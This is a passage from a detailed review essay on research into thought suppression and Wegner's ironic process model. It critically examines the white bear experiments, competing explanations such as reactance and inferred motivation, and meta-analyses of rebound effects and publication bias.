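Slepian and colleagues then tested whether the setting could have the same effect as an explanation. They measured accessibility with a colour-naming task, in a setting that felt like a test, while the students were under mental load. Evaluation was no more accessible to students who suppressed it than to students who concentrated on it. The inference account predicts this, since people taking a test can easily explain why evaluation is on their minds. Wegner's model gives no reason why the setting would stop suppression from making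 the thought more accessible. But a test may also make everyone think about evaluation, including the students concentrating on it, and this could hide an effect of suppression.

Doubts about Förster's work complicate the evidence for the inference account. The Embassy of Good Science's *Fresh Misconduct Charges Hit Dutch Social Psychology* reports that a national research integrity panel found evidence of data manipulation in his work. The University of Amsterdam, his former employer, later commissioned three statistical experts to examine his publications. Retraction Watch's *Yet another investigation casts doubt on Förster's findings he responds with outrage* (2015) reports that the experts concluded the results of many experiments were more linear than random variation should allow. They classed the publications as having strong, unclear or no statistical evidence of low veracity.

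Förster rejected the findings. Liberman and Denzler had written some of the papers with him. In *Evidence can only strengthen a prior belief in low data veracity* (2015), they objected that the review relied solely on statistics and used a method from the anonymous complaint against him.

The review covered only articles from Förster's years in Amsterdam, which began in 2007, so it did not examine the 2000 and 2001 papers on which the inference account rests. *Aggressive, funny and thirsty* (2010), which extended the account from thoughts to behaviour, does date from his Amsterdam period. It reported that people drank more after suppressing thoughts of thirst and laughed more after suppressing laughter. Experiments by other groups, such as Slepian and colleagues, are the safer evidence for now.

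### Reactance and permission to fail

The inference account and repeated priming both depend on earlier lapses or difficulty, so, as Wallaert and colleagues point out, neither can explain why someone thinks of the bear the first time. Reactance can explain it, because the urge to defy a ban can begin as soon as a person hears it.

In 1987 Wegner and colleagues rejected reactance partly because they saw no reason why a ban should arouse more reactance than an order. Wallaert and colleagues tested this in a pilot study with 181 students. Some had to eat candy, some had to leave it alone, and the rest received no instruction. On a scale from 1 to 9, those who had to leave the candy alone felt more restricted in their freedom to eat it (6.81) than those without instructions (5.80). Those who had to eat it felt no more restricted in their freedom to eat other things than those without instructions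 (4.28 against 4.39). In a similar study, a ban on using an asterisk in a password made people feel much less free, while an order to use one had no reliable effect.

Wallaert and colleagues explain the difference with Wegner's point that one definite target is easier to search for than everything else. Someone who is told not to think of white bears and wants to defy the instruction knows exactly what to think of, whereas someone who wants to defy an order to think of them has to come up with something unrelated.

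Reactance alone doesn't explain why mental load makes suppression harder. Wallaert and colleagues combine it with the attentional myopia model, in which people with little attention to spare respond mainly to the strongest pressure on them. Load should then increase lapses when the urge to defy the ban is stronger than the wish to comply, and reduce them when it is weaker. Wegner's model predicts that load will make suppression harder in either case. Earlier studies of eating found both effects, with people under load eating more when food was the most prominent cue and less when reminders of their diet were.

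Wallaert and colleagues tried to reduce reactance by adding permission to the usual instruction. Some students heard only that they should try not to think of a white bear, and others also heard "but of course if you need to, feel free". People who read the two instructions said the version with permission put them under less pressure and aroused less reactance. In a preliminary study of 171 students, those given permission reported that the bear took up somewhat less of their attention (4.80 against 5.46 on a scale from 1 to 7).

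The main experiment had 108 students. Each wrote down their thoughts for five minutes and made a check mark whenever they thought of a white bear. Meanwhile, they had to remember either a one-digit or a nine-digit number. The table shows the average number of check marks.

| Instruction | One-digit number | Nine-digit number |
|---|---|---|
| Try not to think of a white bear | 3.19 | 6.00 |
| Try not to, but feel free if you need to | 2.77 | 3.19 |

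The longer number nearly doubled the lapses under the usual instruction (p = .002) but made no reliable difference when people had permission to think of the bear. The evidence that permission changes the effect of load is the interaction between the two, which was significant only at p = .040, so it is weaker than the gap between 6.00 and 3.19 might make it seem. The experiment also had no group that was free to think about anything, so it can't show whether equally busy people who weren't trying to suppress the thought would have had fewer than six lapses.

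Permission may have changed more than reactance. Wallaert and colleagues asked 40 other students how hard they had tried to suppress the thought, and the answers were almost the same under both instructions. In a larger sample of 339, though, students with permission reported less effort (4.53 against 5.23 out of 9). Wallaert and colleagues reply that this is still substantial effort, and that an easier task needs less. They also argue that existing ironic process accounts can't easily explain their main result. But permission to think of the bear if necessary gives people less reason to monitor for it strictly, and Wegner's model also predicts fewer lapses with less monitoring.

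Wallaert and colleagues also tried to rule out an inference explanation, in which people lapse because the instruction makes them expect to want the thought. If that were right, adding permission to the instruction should lower ratings of how motivated the experimenter expected people to be to think of the bear. They collected these ratings from 78 students. The ratings were higher for the instruction with permission (7.03 against 6.23), but the difference was not statistically significant.

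This deals with only one version of the inference account. In Liberman and Förster's main version, people who find suppression unexpectedly hard infer that they want to think of the forbidden thing. Permission to lapse implies that some difficulty is normal, so a student who lapses has less reason to conclude that they want to think of bears. This version therefore predicts the benefit of permission that Wallaert and colleagues found.

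The 2023 experiments show that the wording of the instruction can change how people cope under load, but not why. Studying people who choose for themselves to suppress a thought would test reactance more directly. Wallaert and colleagues expect such people to succeed even under load, because suppression serves their own goals and no experimenter has imposed it. If they lapsed under load as often as people who had been ordered to avoid the thought, that would be evidence against reactance as the cause.

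### Could any result refute Wegner's model?

It would count against the 1994 model if people suppressing a thought under load had it no more often than equally busy people who had heard the target mentioned but were free to think of it. Load would then have made control fail without making it backfire. It would also count against the model if, during concentration, load made irrelevant material only as accessible as relevant material. It would be even more damaging if load disrupted the search for the target as much as the search for distractions, because the model's prediction depends on the monitoring process, which searches for the target, needing less attention than the search for distractions.

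The model's supporters could explain such results away by arguing that the load was too light to disturb the operating process, or so heavy that people forgot about suppression. Wallaert and colleagues try to choose loads between these extremes, and they report that much harder tasks can stop people from attending to anything else. Supporters could also say that the participants had given up trying, or were so practised that they no longer needed to monitor. Participants can't report whether they were monitoring, since the process is supposed to be unconscious. If researchers choose among these explanations only after seeing the results, they can reconcile the model with almost any result.

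Researchers can prevent this by fixing the load and the measure of the target thought in advance. The measure matters because reports and reaction times often disagree, and accepting either one gives the model two chances to pass. Researchers also need to check that participants still intended to suppress the thought and that load made it harder to find distractions. If these checks succeeded and suppression still didn't backfire in several experiments, the model would have failed a fair test. Wegner's model can therefore be refuted, though probably not by an experiment that measures only lapses.

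The rival explanations could also each be partly right, since a person might resent a ban, monitor for the thought and misread the difficulty at the same time. The table shows where the explanations make different predictions.

| Explanation | When the target should return | What should prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Operating and monitoring processes | During suppression, especially under mental load | Enough free attention, highly practised control, or giving up the attempt |
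| Negative cuing | After suppression, when the person meets the things they used as distractions | A single substitute thought, or a change of setting |
| Repeated priming | After suppression, most of all in people who lapsed often | Few lapses, or a long enough delay |
| Unfinished goal | After suppression that the person regards as incomplete | Believing that the attempt succeeded |
| Inferred motivation | Once suppression proves unexpectedly difficult | Another explanation for the difficulty, or a chance to express the thought |
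| Reactance | As soon as someone imposes a ban, especially if load leaves little attention for complying | Permission to lapse, or choosing freely to suppress |

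## Does a busy mind bring the unwanted thought back?

Wegner's 1994 model predicts that mental load makes suppression backfire rather than just fail. The ideal test needs four groups. Two groups try to suppress a target thought, one under load and one without it. The other two hear the same target mentioned but are free to think of anything, again with and without load. Suppression has failed if load raises the suppressors' count of target thoughts to that of the free thinkers under load, and it has backfired if load raises the count above that level. The main experiments, nearly all by Wegner and his collaborators, differ in how close they come to this design.

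### Saying the forbidden word

Wegner and Erber (1992), in *The Hyperaccessibility of Suppressed Thoughts*, used time pressure as the load. Participants either tried not to think of a target word, such as "house", or concentrated on it, while answering each prompt word with a word they associated with it. Some prompts, such as "home", were related to the target. Under time pressure, people suppressing the target word answered related prompts with it more often than people concentrating on it.

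The people who were avoiding the word said it more than the people who were trying to keep it in mind. This could mean that suppressors said the word more than they otherwise would have, that concentrators said it less, or both. In Wegner's model, load makes concentration backfire too, so other words should come to mind more easily for the concentrators.

Suppose, using invented figures, that people who had merely heard "house" mentioned would give it in answer to 30 per cent of the related prompts. If suppressors also gave it to 30 per cent and concentrators to 20 per cent, the gap would be in the direction that Wegner and Erber found. But the suppressors would only have lost control, since they would give the word no more often than people who had merely heard it. A control group that only heard the word mentioned could have ruled this out.

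The second experiment in *The Hyperaccessibility of Suppressed Thoughts* measured how long people took to name the colour of a word's letters. Under load, people who were suppressing thoughts of the word took longer than people who were concentrating on it, and longer than people who were suppressing without load. Load may slow everyone down, which could explain the second difference but not the first. The word was probably more accessible to the suppressors, although some of them may have been startled to see the forbidden word on the screen. This experiment, too, compared suppression with concentration, so it doesn't show that suppressing a word under load is worse than leaving it alone.

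In *How to Think, Say, or Do Precisely the Worst Thing*, Wegner acknowledges that ironic effects are often small and that experimenters often need artificial mental load or time pressure to produce them. *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* pools many such studies to estimate the size of load's effect.

### Trying to change a mood

The mood experiment in *Ironic processes in the mental control of mood and mood-related thought* came closer to the ideal design. In that experiment, trying to control mood while rehearsing a nine-digit number had the opposite of the intended effect. The experiment also had a group that recalled a happy or sad event without any instructions about mood.

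The group without instructions matters because memories affect mood by themselves. Someone who recalls a funeral, tries to cheer up and ends up sadder may just have failed to resist the memory. To show a reversal, they would have to end up sadder than someone who recalled a funeral under the same mental load without trying to cheer up.

Frustration probably doesn't explain the whole result. Rehearsing a long number while trying to cheer up might put anyone in a bad mood, but it wouldn't make people feel better when they were trying to feel worse. A wish to please the experimenter doesn't explain it either, since participants knew which mood they were supposed to be in and reported the opposite.

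The reversal may have been stronger when people tried not to feel an emotion than when they tried to feel one. Mamat, Levy and Bayley (2024), in *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing*, quote the original description of people as "clearly unsuccessful" in the first case but only "marginally unsuccessful" in the second. This would fit Wegner's expectation that suppression backfires more readily than concentration.

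### Trying to relax

The model also applies to bodily states and to movements such as golf putts. Wegner, Broome and Blumberg (1997), in *Ironic Effects of Trying to Relax Under Stress*, measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat and so indicates arousal without relying on what they report.

In the first experiment, 48 students at the University of Virginia either listened to two minutes of instructions for relaxing their bodies part by part or heard that it didn't matter whether they relaxed. They then sat for five minutes while remembering either a nine-digit or a one-digit number. Among those trying to relax, the longer number led to higher skin conductance, so the heavier memory load had made them less successful at relaxing.

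To show a reversal, the students who tried to relax while remembering the long number also had to be more aroused than those who remembered it without trying to relax. On average they were, but the difference was not statistically significant. The students' ratings of how relaxed they felt didn't show the effect. The analysis also left out four students, all from the high-load groups, who had forgotten too much of the long number. Leaving them out may have made the randomly assigned groups less comparable.

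Wegner and colleagues suspected that sitting in a comfortable chair had given the students too little tension to monitor. In the second experiment, with 87 students, they asked some to become completely relaxed as quickly as possible. After five minutes, everyone answered the same questions aloud, completing word analogies and repeating strings of digits backwards. Half believed this was an intelligence test, which served as the high load, and the others were told that nobody was concerned about their scores. The table shows how far skin conductance rose above its baseline during the questions, in microsiemens.

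| Instruction | Described as an intelligence test | Described as unimportant |
|---|---|---|
| Try to relax | 6.02 | 3.58 |
| Don't try to relax | 3.85 | 4.36 |

Among students who believed they were taking an intelligence test, those trying to relax were more aroused than those who weren't (F(1, 83) = 4.05, p < .05). Both groups were under the same load, so trying to relax had the opposite of its intended effect. The test itself doesn't seem to have caused the arousal, since students who weren't trying to relax were no more aroused by it than by the unimportant questions.

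The evidence is marginal, though. The interaction, which tests whether the effect of trying to relax depended on load, fell just short of significance at the 5 per cent level (F(1, 83) = 3.60, p < .07; the cutoff was about 3.96). An analysis that also included the periods before and after the questions found a reliable difference in the overall pattern (F(2, 166) = 4.44, p < .05).

Before the questions began, the students trying to relax were already slightly more aroused than at baseline, by 0.20 microsiemens, while the others were 0.52 below it (p < .01). Wegner and colleagues call this an immediate ironic effect. However, the students had nothing to do yet except relax, and under the model, control should usually succeed when people have attention to spare. The instruction stressed the importance of relaxing thoroughly and quickly, so it may have been stressful in itself.

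The comparison group was not entirely neutral either. In the first wave of 37 students, those in the comparison condition only had to sit there, but some tried to relax anyway. In the second wave of 50, the experimenters therefore told the comparison students that trying to relax might disturb the readings, and that they should let themselves feel any excitement that arose. Wallaert and colleagues later gave people similar permission to think of the white bear, and this reduced the effect of load. Being allowed to feel nervous may have kept these students calmer. Wegner and colleagues found no sign that the results differed between the waves, but with so few students in each group they could easily have missed a difference.

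Unlike the mood experiment, neither relaxation experiment included people aiming for the opposite state. Wegner and colleagues say such a group would help rule out the possibility that load merely frustrates people who are trying to relax. Their model predicts that people who try to become aroused under load will grow calmer.

### Trying to fall asleep

The clearest reversal comes from a sleep study, *Ironic effects of sleep urgency*. Ansfield, Wegner and Bowser (1996) asked normal sleepers to fall asleep either as quickly as they could or whenever they wanted. Some listened to restful new age music, and others to John Philip Sousa's marches, which served as the high load. People who tried to fall asleep quickly did so sooner than those who weren't trying when the music was restful, but took longer when they heard the marches.

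This study compares people who are trying to fall asleep quickly with people who aren't, under both low and high load. Those who are trying do better under low load but worse under high load. This can't show that monitoring is the cause, though, because a person in a hurry to sleep is likely to find a march more annoying than a person with no deadline would, and annoyance keeps people awake. Ansfield and colleagues could have tested this with a load that took up as much attention but was pleasant to listen to.

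Iwaki, Tanaka and Hori (2003), in *The effects of preferred familiar music on falling asleep*, studied twenty students who usually listened to music at bedtime. The students napped in a laboratory while sensors recorded their sleep. Those with music they liked reached stage 2 sleep, the stage after the first light doze, sooner than those without music. The tendency reversed when participants tried to fall asleep quickly.

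The result suggests that music can interfere with sleep even when the listener doesn't dislike it. But the experiment compared music with silence, and familiar music may take up very little attention. The experiment therefore only indirectly supports the idea that mental load makes trying to sleep counterproductive.

### Is the monitoring process automatic?

*When the Antidote is the Poison* calls monitoring an "unconscious, automatic search". Psychologists usually call a process automatic if it runs without intention or awareness, can't be stopped, and needs little attention. The prediction about load requires only the weaker claim, made in *Ironic processes of mental control*, that monitoring takes less mental capacity than the operating process.

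Four experiments used a lexical decision task, in which people see a string of letters and decide as fast as possible whether it is a word, to test how automatic monitoring is. People usually respond faster if something has already made the word more accessible, an effect called priming. Participants monitored for a target word, and the experiments measured how much monitoring primed that word. The task gives participants few clues about what the experimenter expects. Such clues may have influenced the results of earlier research.

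Monitoring did prime the target, and the amount of priming didn't depend on the interval between the start of one stimulus and the start of the next. This fits an automatic process, since deliberate expectations usually take time to build up. But participants could increase the priming at will, and mental load reduced it. When told to prevent the priming, they succeeded unless they were under load.

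These results count against the claim that monitoring is fully automatic, because people could control its effects and it seemed to need attention. The prediction about load could still hold if load weakens monitoring less than it weakens the search for distractions.

In the invented example of the dinner guest, monitoring added three thoughts of the divorce during the evening, and the operating process prevented six. Suppose that load leaves monitoring with a fraction *a* of its strength and the operating process with a fraction *b*. Suppression then backfires only if 3*a* is greater than 6*b*, so monitoring must keep more than twice as large a fraction of its strength as the operating process does.

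If load cuts the operating process to a third of its strength, that process prevents two thoughts instead of six. Monitoring at full strength still adds three, so the guest thinks of the divorce one more time than someone who isn't trying to avoid it. If load also halves monitoring, monitoring adds only one and a half thoughts, and the guest is still slightly better off for trying. Weaker monitoring under load makes a reversal less likely but doesn't rule it out. To find out which case applies, researchers would need to measure how much the same load weakens each process.

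Wegner's model gets more support from the people who were trying to prevent the word from being primed. They could do so only while they had attention to spare, as the model predicts. They lost control under load, but this does not necessarily show a reversal, because the priming that returned may have been no stronger than in people who had never tried to prevent it.

Participants in these experiments also deliberately watched for the word. They may have used a conscious strategy, such as repeating the word to themselves, that the mental load disrupted. The unconscious monitoring in Wegner's model might continue under the same load.

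In *The gravity of unwanted thoughts*, Najmi and Wegner (2008) used the same kind of task with people who were suppressing a word or concentrating on it. People suppressing a word under load recognised it faster after seeing a related word. Seeing the suppressed word did not speed up recognition of the related word to the same degree. A search for reminders of the target could produce this pattern. In the dinner example, the host's remark about the large house brings the divorce to mind, but the divorce needn't make the guest think of large houses.

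The asymmetry suggests that suppression under load does more than make a whole topic easier to think about, but it doesn't show that monitoring for the unwanted thought is unconscious or impossible to stop. For now, it is safer to call monitoring "less demanding than finding distractions" than "automatic".

### Load or task switching?

Mamat and colleagues question whether load experiments provide any evidence about monitoring. They point out that a second task makes people switch between tasks, and switching might bring the unwanted thought back by itself. If so, the results wouldn't require an ironic monitoring process. Their paper contains no new experiment and is part of a case for reconsidering suppression as a treatment for traumatic memories.

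They suggest several ways this could happen. Switching between tasks can improve memory for material irrelevant to the task and impair memory for relevant material. It can interrupt distractions that depend on repetition, such as playing a tune in one's head. It can also inhibit suppression itself. In a word-association experiment, for example, a person has to suppress a target, listen to a prompt and then say an associated word. The person has to set suppression aside to do the other two tasks, and resuming it takes time and causes errors.

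Mamat and colleagues also explain the mood experiment by suggesting that retrieving the number could bring other recent material back into working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. They argue too that suppression needs some early lapses before it can take hold, so experimenters who stop too soon measure lapses at their peak. They think it quite possible that suppression under load would not backfire if the load required no switching.

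The best available reply is that some of the experiments used loads that didn't add a task. Time pressure gave people less time for the same word associations. The people trying to sleep didn't have to respond to Sousa's marches. In the second relaxation experiment, both load groups answered the same questions, so they had to switch equally often and differed only in what they believed about the questions.

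These examples don't settle the question. Time pressure may leave people too little time to recover from each switch. Marching music, or worry about one's intelligence, can repeatedly pull attention away from sleep or relaxation, causing switches the experimenters didn't ask for. The sleep and relaxation experiments also didn't measure thoughts.

The objection also has a problem. If switching only disrupts suppression, people should think of the target about as often as if they had never tried to suppress it, not more often. Better memory for irrelevant material might make them think of it more often, but when people are answering prompts, a target they have merely heard mentioned is as irrelevant as one they are suppressing. Switching should therefore make the target more accessible to both groups. If it did so only for the suppressors, something about suppression would have to explain why.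 Wegner and Erber's experiments can't show whether this happens, because every participant was either suppressing the target or concentrating on it.

A new experiment could vary attention and switching separately. One group would use a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving dot throughout the session, which takes up attention continuously. Another would hear a tone every few seconds and say whether a number on the screen was odd or even, an easy task that forces people to switch often. A third group would do neither. In each group, half the participants would suppress a word and half would hear it mentioned but be free to think of anything. Everyone would make the same lexical decisions at the same moments, so any switching caused by the measurement would be equal across groups.

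| Second task | If monitoring under load is the cause | If task switching is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Following the dot | The word becomes more accessible to suppressors than to free thinkers | Suppressors show no such increase |
| Judging numbers at each tone | Little or no reversal, because people have attention to spare between tones | The word becomes more accessible as switches become more frequent |

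The experimenters would first need to confirm that following the dot makes it harder to think of distractions. They would also need to check that people weren't alternating between following the dot and suppressing the thought, since this would reintroduce switching. Alternation should show up as bursts of error in the cursor's position.

A long session would also test the claim about early lapses. If Mamat and colleagues are right, lapses should become less frequent as suppression takes hold, even under continued load. Wegner's model does not predict this decline while people are still trying to suppress the word and the load still disrupts their search for distractions, unless suppression becomes automatic with practice.

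## How reliable are the rebound and the effect of mental load?

Most of the experiments described so far are too small to settle whether suppression backfires, so the best guide to reliability is meta-analyses, which pool many experiments. Three meta-analyses, published in 2001, 2012 and 2020, all found a small rebound on average. Only the 2020 one separated experiments with mental load from those without it, and it found immediate enhancement only under load.

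### Three meta-analyses

*Paradoxical effects of thought suppression* (Abramowitz, Tolin and Street, 2001) pooled controlled studies and found a small to moderate rebound. The size of the rebound depended on the target thought and how the studies measured its frequency. People with a clinical diagnosis didn't show a larger rebound than others, though few of the studies included them.

In *Psychopathology and thought suppression*, Magee, Harden and Teachman (2012) compared non-clinical samples with people who had a diagnosis and with "analogue" samples, meaning people with similar symptoms but no diagnosis. They expected thoughts to recur more in the last two groups, but found no overall difference. People with symptoms of obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) even had somewhat fewer recurrences during suppression than non-clinical samples.

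In both meta-analyses, people had fewer target thoughts while suppressing than the comparison groups did, so neither found immediate enhancement overall. In *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, Wang and colleagues call these averages misleading because Wegner predicted immediate enhancement only under mental load. The 2001 meta-analysis didn't test load, and the 2012 one gave no separate figures for it.

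Wang and colleagues searched for English-language experiments up to December 2018. An experiment qualified if it had a group given ordinary suppression instructions (focused distraction didn't count), a measure of the target during or after suppression, and a control group told to think about the target. They read 170 papers and theses in full and kept 31, which supplied 83 effect sizes.

Each effect size (*d*) is the suppressors' average score minus the controls' average score, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores within the groups). A positive *d* means that suppression backfired relative to the controls. For each average *d*, the last column of the table gives the chance that a randomly chosen suppressor scores higher than a randomly chosen control, assuming bell-shaped scores with equal spread. That chance would be 50 per cent if suppression had no effect.

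| Effect | Comparisons | People | Average *d* | 95% interval | Chance that a suppressor scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate enhancement without load | 35 | 1,537 | –1.38 | –1.84 to –0.93 | about 16% |
| Immediate enhancement with load | 7 | 355 | 0.34 | 0.07 to 0.61 | about 60% |
| Rebound | 41 | 1,636 | 0.19 | 0.02 to 0.35 | about 55% |

The rebound is therefore hard to see in individuals. If you randomly paired a hundred people who had suppressed a thought with a hundred who hadn't, the person who had suppressed it would have more target thoughts afterwards in about 55 of the pairs.

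Load made no detectable difference to the rebound, but only three comparisons, with 81 people in total, tested this. Their average was 0.08, with an interval from –0.75 to 0.90, which is too wide to support a useful conclusion.

### Is it the load or the measure?

The estimate for immediate enhancement under load rests on seven comparisons from four papers. Wegner and Erber's two experiments gave 0.54 and 0.76, two by Slepian and colleagues gave 0.45 and 0.20, and one by Cioffi and Holloway gave 0.81. The other two came from Magee and Zinbarg's study of people suppressing a negative memory and showed the opposite effect (–0.28 and –0.65).

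In Cioffi and Holloway's study, the load was having to tolerate pain, which was also what people were trying not to think about. This makes it a poor test of what happens when something unrelated takes up attention. But without it, the average weighted by sample size falls only from about 0.36 to 0.30.

The measures are a more serious problem. The five comparisons that found enhancement under load all used measures other than self-report, such as colour-naming times or word associations, and the two that didn't find it used self-report. The next table sorts all 42 comparisons by type of measure and shows how many of each type found more of the target among the suppressors, based on the effect sizes that Wang and colleagues list for each study.

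| | Self-report | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Without load | 4 of 34 | 1 of 1 |
| With load | 0 of 2 | 5 of 5 |

The type of measure predicts the direction of the result in 38 of the 42 comparisons, and load predicts it in 35. The evidence is consistent with the claim that load makes suppression backfire, but equally consistent with the claim that suppression makes a thought more accessible with or without load, and that people don't report it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the type of measure may be a second moderator, and that participants may under-report lapses to appear to have followed the instructions.

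Experiments that use indirect measures without mental load could separate the two explanations, but the meta-analysis includes only one, by Merckelbach and colleagues. Its measure is coded as something other than self-report, and it shows a large enhancement of 0.99. That figure probably comes from their skin measurements, which don't show how often people thought of a bear.

In a 2010 experiment without mental load, Giuliano and Wicha collected self-reports and recorded the brain's electrical responses. The suppressors reported far fewer target thoughts than the controls, but their brain responses suggested that the suppressed meaning was still active. Wang and colleagues preferred self-reports when a study had both measures, so the experiment counts in their average as –1.57, strongly against immediate enhancement.

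The gap between the averages of the load and no-load experiments is very large (1.73, with an interval from 1.19 to 2.26). But most of the load experiments put everyone under load, and few randomly assigned people to load or no load. The gap therefore comes from comparing experiments that differed in laboratory, target and task as well as load.

### How much of the rebound survives correction?

Small studies give noisy results. If journals mainly publish the ones with striking effects, the small published studies will show larger effects than the big ones. Researchers can look for this by fitting a line through the effect sizes:

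*d* = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × SE

SE is a study's standard error, which is larger in smaller studies. If *b*₁ is zero, the effect doesn't vary with study size. The corrected estimate is *b*₀, the effect expected from a study large enough to have no sampling error. This method is called the precision-effect test, or PET. A variant called PEESE uses the square of SE instead, and statisticians recommend it when PET finds an effect that differs from zero.

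For the rebound, PET gives –0.18, a small but statistically significant effect in the opposite direction to a rebound. PEESE gives –0.07, which isn't distinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues warn against concluding that there is no rebound, because both corrections assume one true effect for all studies and become unreliable when effects vary a lot, as they do here. By the usual measure of heterogeneity, about 72 per cent of the variation between rebound results is beyond what chance would produce. In a new setting, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about –0.6 to 1.0.

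The correction comes from the four largest samples, with 87 to 144 people each. In all four, people had slightly fewer target thoughts after suppression (–0.12 to –0.19). Three of these samples come from Rutledge and his collaborators, who compared people with their own baseline instead of with a control group. People who have already spent one period on the target may have less to say about it two periods later, which could hide a rebound. The small-study pattern may therefore partly reflect this difference in design.

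Comparing published and unpublished work gives a more direct sign of publication bias. Six of the 31 studies are unpublished theses, and their eight rebound effects average –0.09, against 0.25 for the 33 published effects. (These averages ignore sample size.) Half of the thesis samples had clinical symptoms, which might matter. The other four average about zero, compared with 0.32 for the published non-clinical samples, but four samples are too few to be sure.

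Missing data may also have affected the result. Eight eligible papers and theses didn't report enough to calculate an effect size. One is a 1998 thesis titled *Nonreplicating white bears and other irrepressible cautions*. Another is Förster and Liberman's 2001 paper, whose account of the rebound assumes that it happens. It isn't clear whether the missing results would have raised or lowered the average.

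In *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, Niczyporuk (2025) reviews this evidence and judges that the rebound has not been replicated sufficiently and that publication bias is likely. She points out that the effect was numerically reversed in 18 per cent of cases in the 2001 meta-analysis and 46 per cent in the 2020 one. If suppression had no later effect, about half the results should be reversed.

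The 46 per cent is good evidence that the rebound is inconsistent, but it is little help in judging publication bias. Among the published results alone, 15 of 33 are reversed, so journals were willing to print reversed results. The evidence for bias comes from the theses and the small-study pattern.

Like immediate enhancement, the rebound depends on the measure used. The four rebound effects coded as something other than self-report range from 0.60 to 0.94, while the 37 coded as self-report average about 0.12. Niczyporuk notes that many studies with indirect measures never check whether those measures agree with people's reports, and that the studies that do check often find no relation.

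The corrections have less effect on immediate enhancement. Without load, PEESE shrinks the average from –1.38 to –0.53, which is still clearly negative. With load, there is no sign of small-study bias (p = .366), though a test on seven results would detect only the most obvious bias. Wang and colleagues report a statistically significant PEESE estimate of 0.52 for load. But the PET estimate of 0.64 isn't significant, and their rule is to use PET in that case. The corrected estimate is therefore too imprecise to confirm the effect of load.

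### What were the controls told to do?

Wang and colleagues included only control groups that had to think about the target. They argue that people trying to suppress a thought or concentrate on it can fail and produce the opposite of what they intended, whereas people who are free to think of anything have no goal to fail at. This choice follows from their definition of an ironic effect, but it means that their averages compare suppression with concentration rather than with unrestricted thought.

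The effect of –1.38 without load mostly shows that people told to think of a bear think of it more than people told not to. Rassin and colleagues' study also included an instruction to think of anything, but the meta-analysis compares suppression only with the instruction to think of white bears, and records an effect of –1.48 for the study.

Niczyporuk takes the negative average as evidence that suppression works while people are doing it. She describes the controls in the standard experiment as free to think of anything, but those in the 2020 meta-analysis had to think about the target. Clark, Ball and Pape's experiment with the taped story supports her conclusion better, because its controls could think of anything. But Slepian and colleagues' experiment on thoughts of evaluation found the opposite, so the result without mental load is inconsistent even with controls of this kind.

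The choice of control leaves the main prediction of Wegner's model about mental load untested. Wang and colleagues attribute the enhancement under load to two changes. The target comes to mind more for people suppressing it and less for people concentrating on it. We can't tell from the average of 0.34 how much each change contributes.

The control group may also make the rebound look larger than it is. In many of these experiments, the control participants had already spent a whole period thinking about the target before the rebound test. If they had run out of things to say about it, the suppressors would mention it more often even if suppression had caused no rebound.

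Clark and colleagues' experiment is the clearest example of a rebound under a free instruction, but the inclusion rule for the 2020 average excludes it. The rule also excludes some experiments that found no rebound.

### White bears and personal worries

People seek therapy for thoughts that trouble them, so it matters whether those thoughts respond to suppression differently from neutral ones such as a white bear. *Suppression of Negative and Neutral Thoughts* tested this by asking each participant to name a negative thought that had been bothering them recently. The researchers randomly assigned participants to work with either that thought or a white bear, and either to suppress it first and then express it freely or to do the reverse.

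Thoughts of white bears declined during the experiment. But people who first suppressed their own negative thought had it nearly three times as often once they had permission to express it.

The threefold rise compares the same people before and after the ban ended, so it doesn't measure rebound. The bear group helps a little as a comparison, since lifting the ban didn't make bear thoughts more frequent. But a current worry returns by itself when nothing is keeping it away, which thoughts of a bear usually don't do.

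Purdon and Clark (2001), in *Suppression of obsession-like thoughts in nonclinical individuals*, tested for rebound more directly. They randomly assigned 219 people to suppress or not suppress a neutral, positive or obsessional thought, and then told everyone not to suppress it. Suppression didn't make any of the three kinds of thought more frequent. People who had suppressed an obsessional thought felt worse afterwards than those who had suppressed a neutral or positive one, but obsessional thoughts may be unpleasant even without suppression.

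In the studies covered by the 2020 meta-analysis, suppressed personal thoughts don't reliably rebound either. Wegner and Gold's study of thoughts about a past relationship had a rebound of 0.78, while Rutledge's 1998 study of people's own unpleasant intrusive thoughts, with more than twice as many participants, had one of –0.19. In Muris and colleagues' study of dental patients, the rebound was 0.65 in patients without a phobia and –0.02 in patients with one, although the phobic patients presumably had more reason to find the thoughts upsetting.

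Trinder and Salkovskis had 32 people deal with their own intrusive thoughts outside the laboratory for four days. The effect for immediate enhancement was 1.67 in favour of suppression backfiring, the largest positive figure in the meta-analysis. Nearly all the other studies lasted ten minutes or less. Suppression may work for a few minutes but wear people down over days, or everyday life may supply the mental load that the laboratory studies left out. With only 32 people, the result could also be due to chance, or, because people reported their own thoughts, the suppressors may have been watching more closely for lapses.

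Neither Abramowitz and colleagues nor Magee and colleagues found a larger rebound in people with a disorder, though we might expect one if suppression turned ordinary worries into disorders. There is no such pattern in the 2020 data either, where seven of the eight rebound effects from samples with anxiety, OCD symptoms, phobia, trauma or tinnitus are negative. However, people with OCD may keep suppressing their intrusive thoughts even when an experimenter tells them not to. If so, the control group is suppressing too, which shrinks any effect of the instruction.

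### Failures to replicate and what would settle the matter

Purdon (2020), in *Thought Suppression*, calls the results of this research "highly inconsistent and heavily influenced by experimental artifact". The results are inconsistent partly because participants have to decide what counts as thinking of a white bear. Niczyporuk asks whether a thought of the bear's teeth counts, or a passing memory of the instruction.

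The rebound comparisons in the 2020 meta-analysis are also small, averaging about 40 people. If the true effect is 0.19, an experiment with 20 people in each group has less than one chance in ten of finding it at the usual 5 per cent threshold. An 80 per cent chance would take about 435 people in each group.

A single study that finds no rebound is therefore weak evidence against a small one. Purdon and Clark's study is among the larger ones, but even if they split their participants evenly between suppressing and not suppressing, it had only about a 30 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.19. It would probably have detected an effect twice as large. A small study that finds a significant rebound will usually overestimate it, because with so few people only a large difference can be significant.

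In 2020, Wang and colleagues called for large preregistered replications across several laboratories, in which researchers fix the method and analysis before collecting data. They prioritized varying suppression and load independently within one experiment. Niczyporuk cites no such replication in her discussion of the white bear method. A multi-laboratory registered replication is under way for the Think/No-Think task, a memory experiment in which suppression tends to make people forget.

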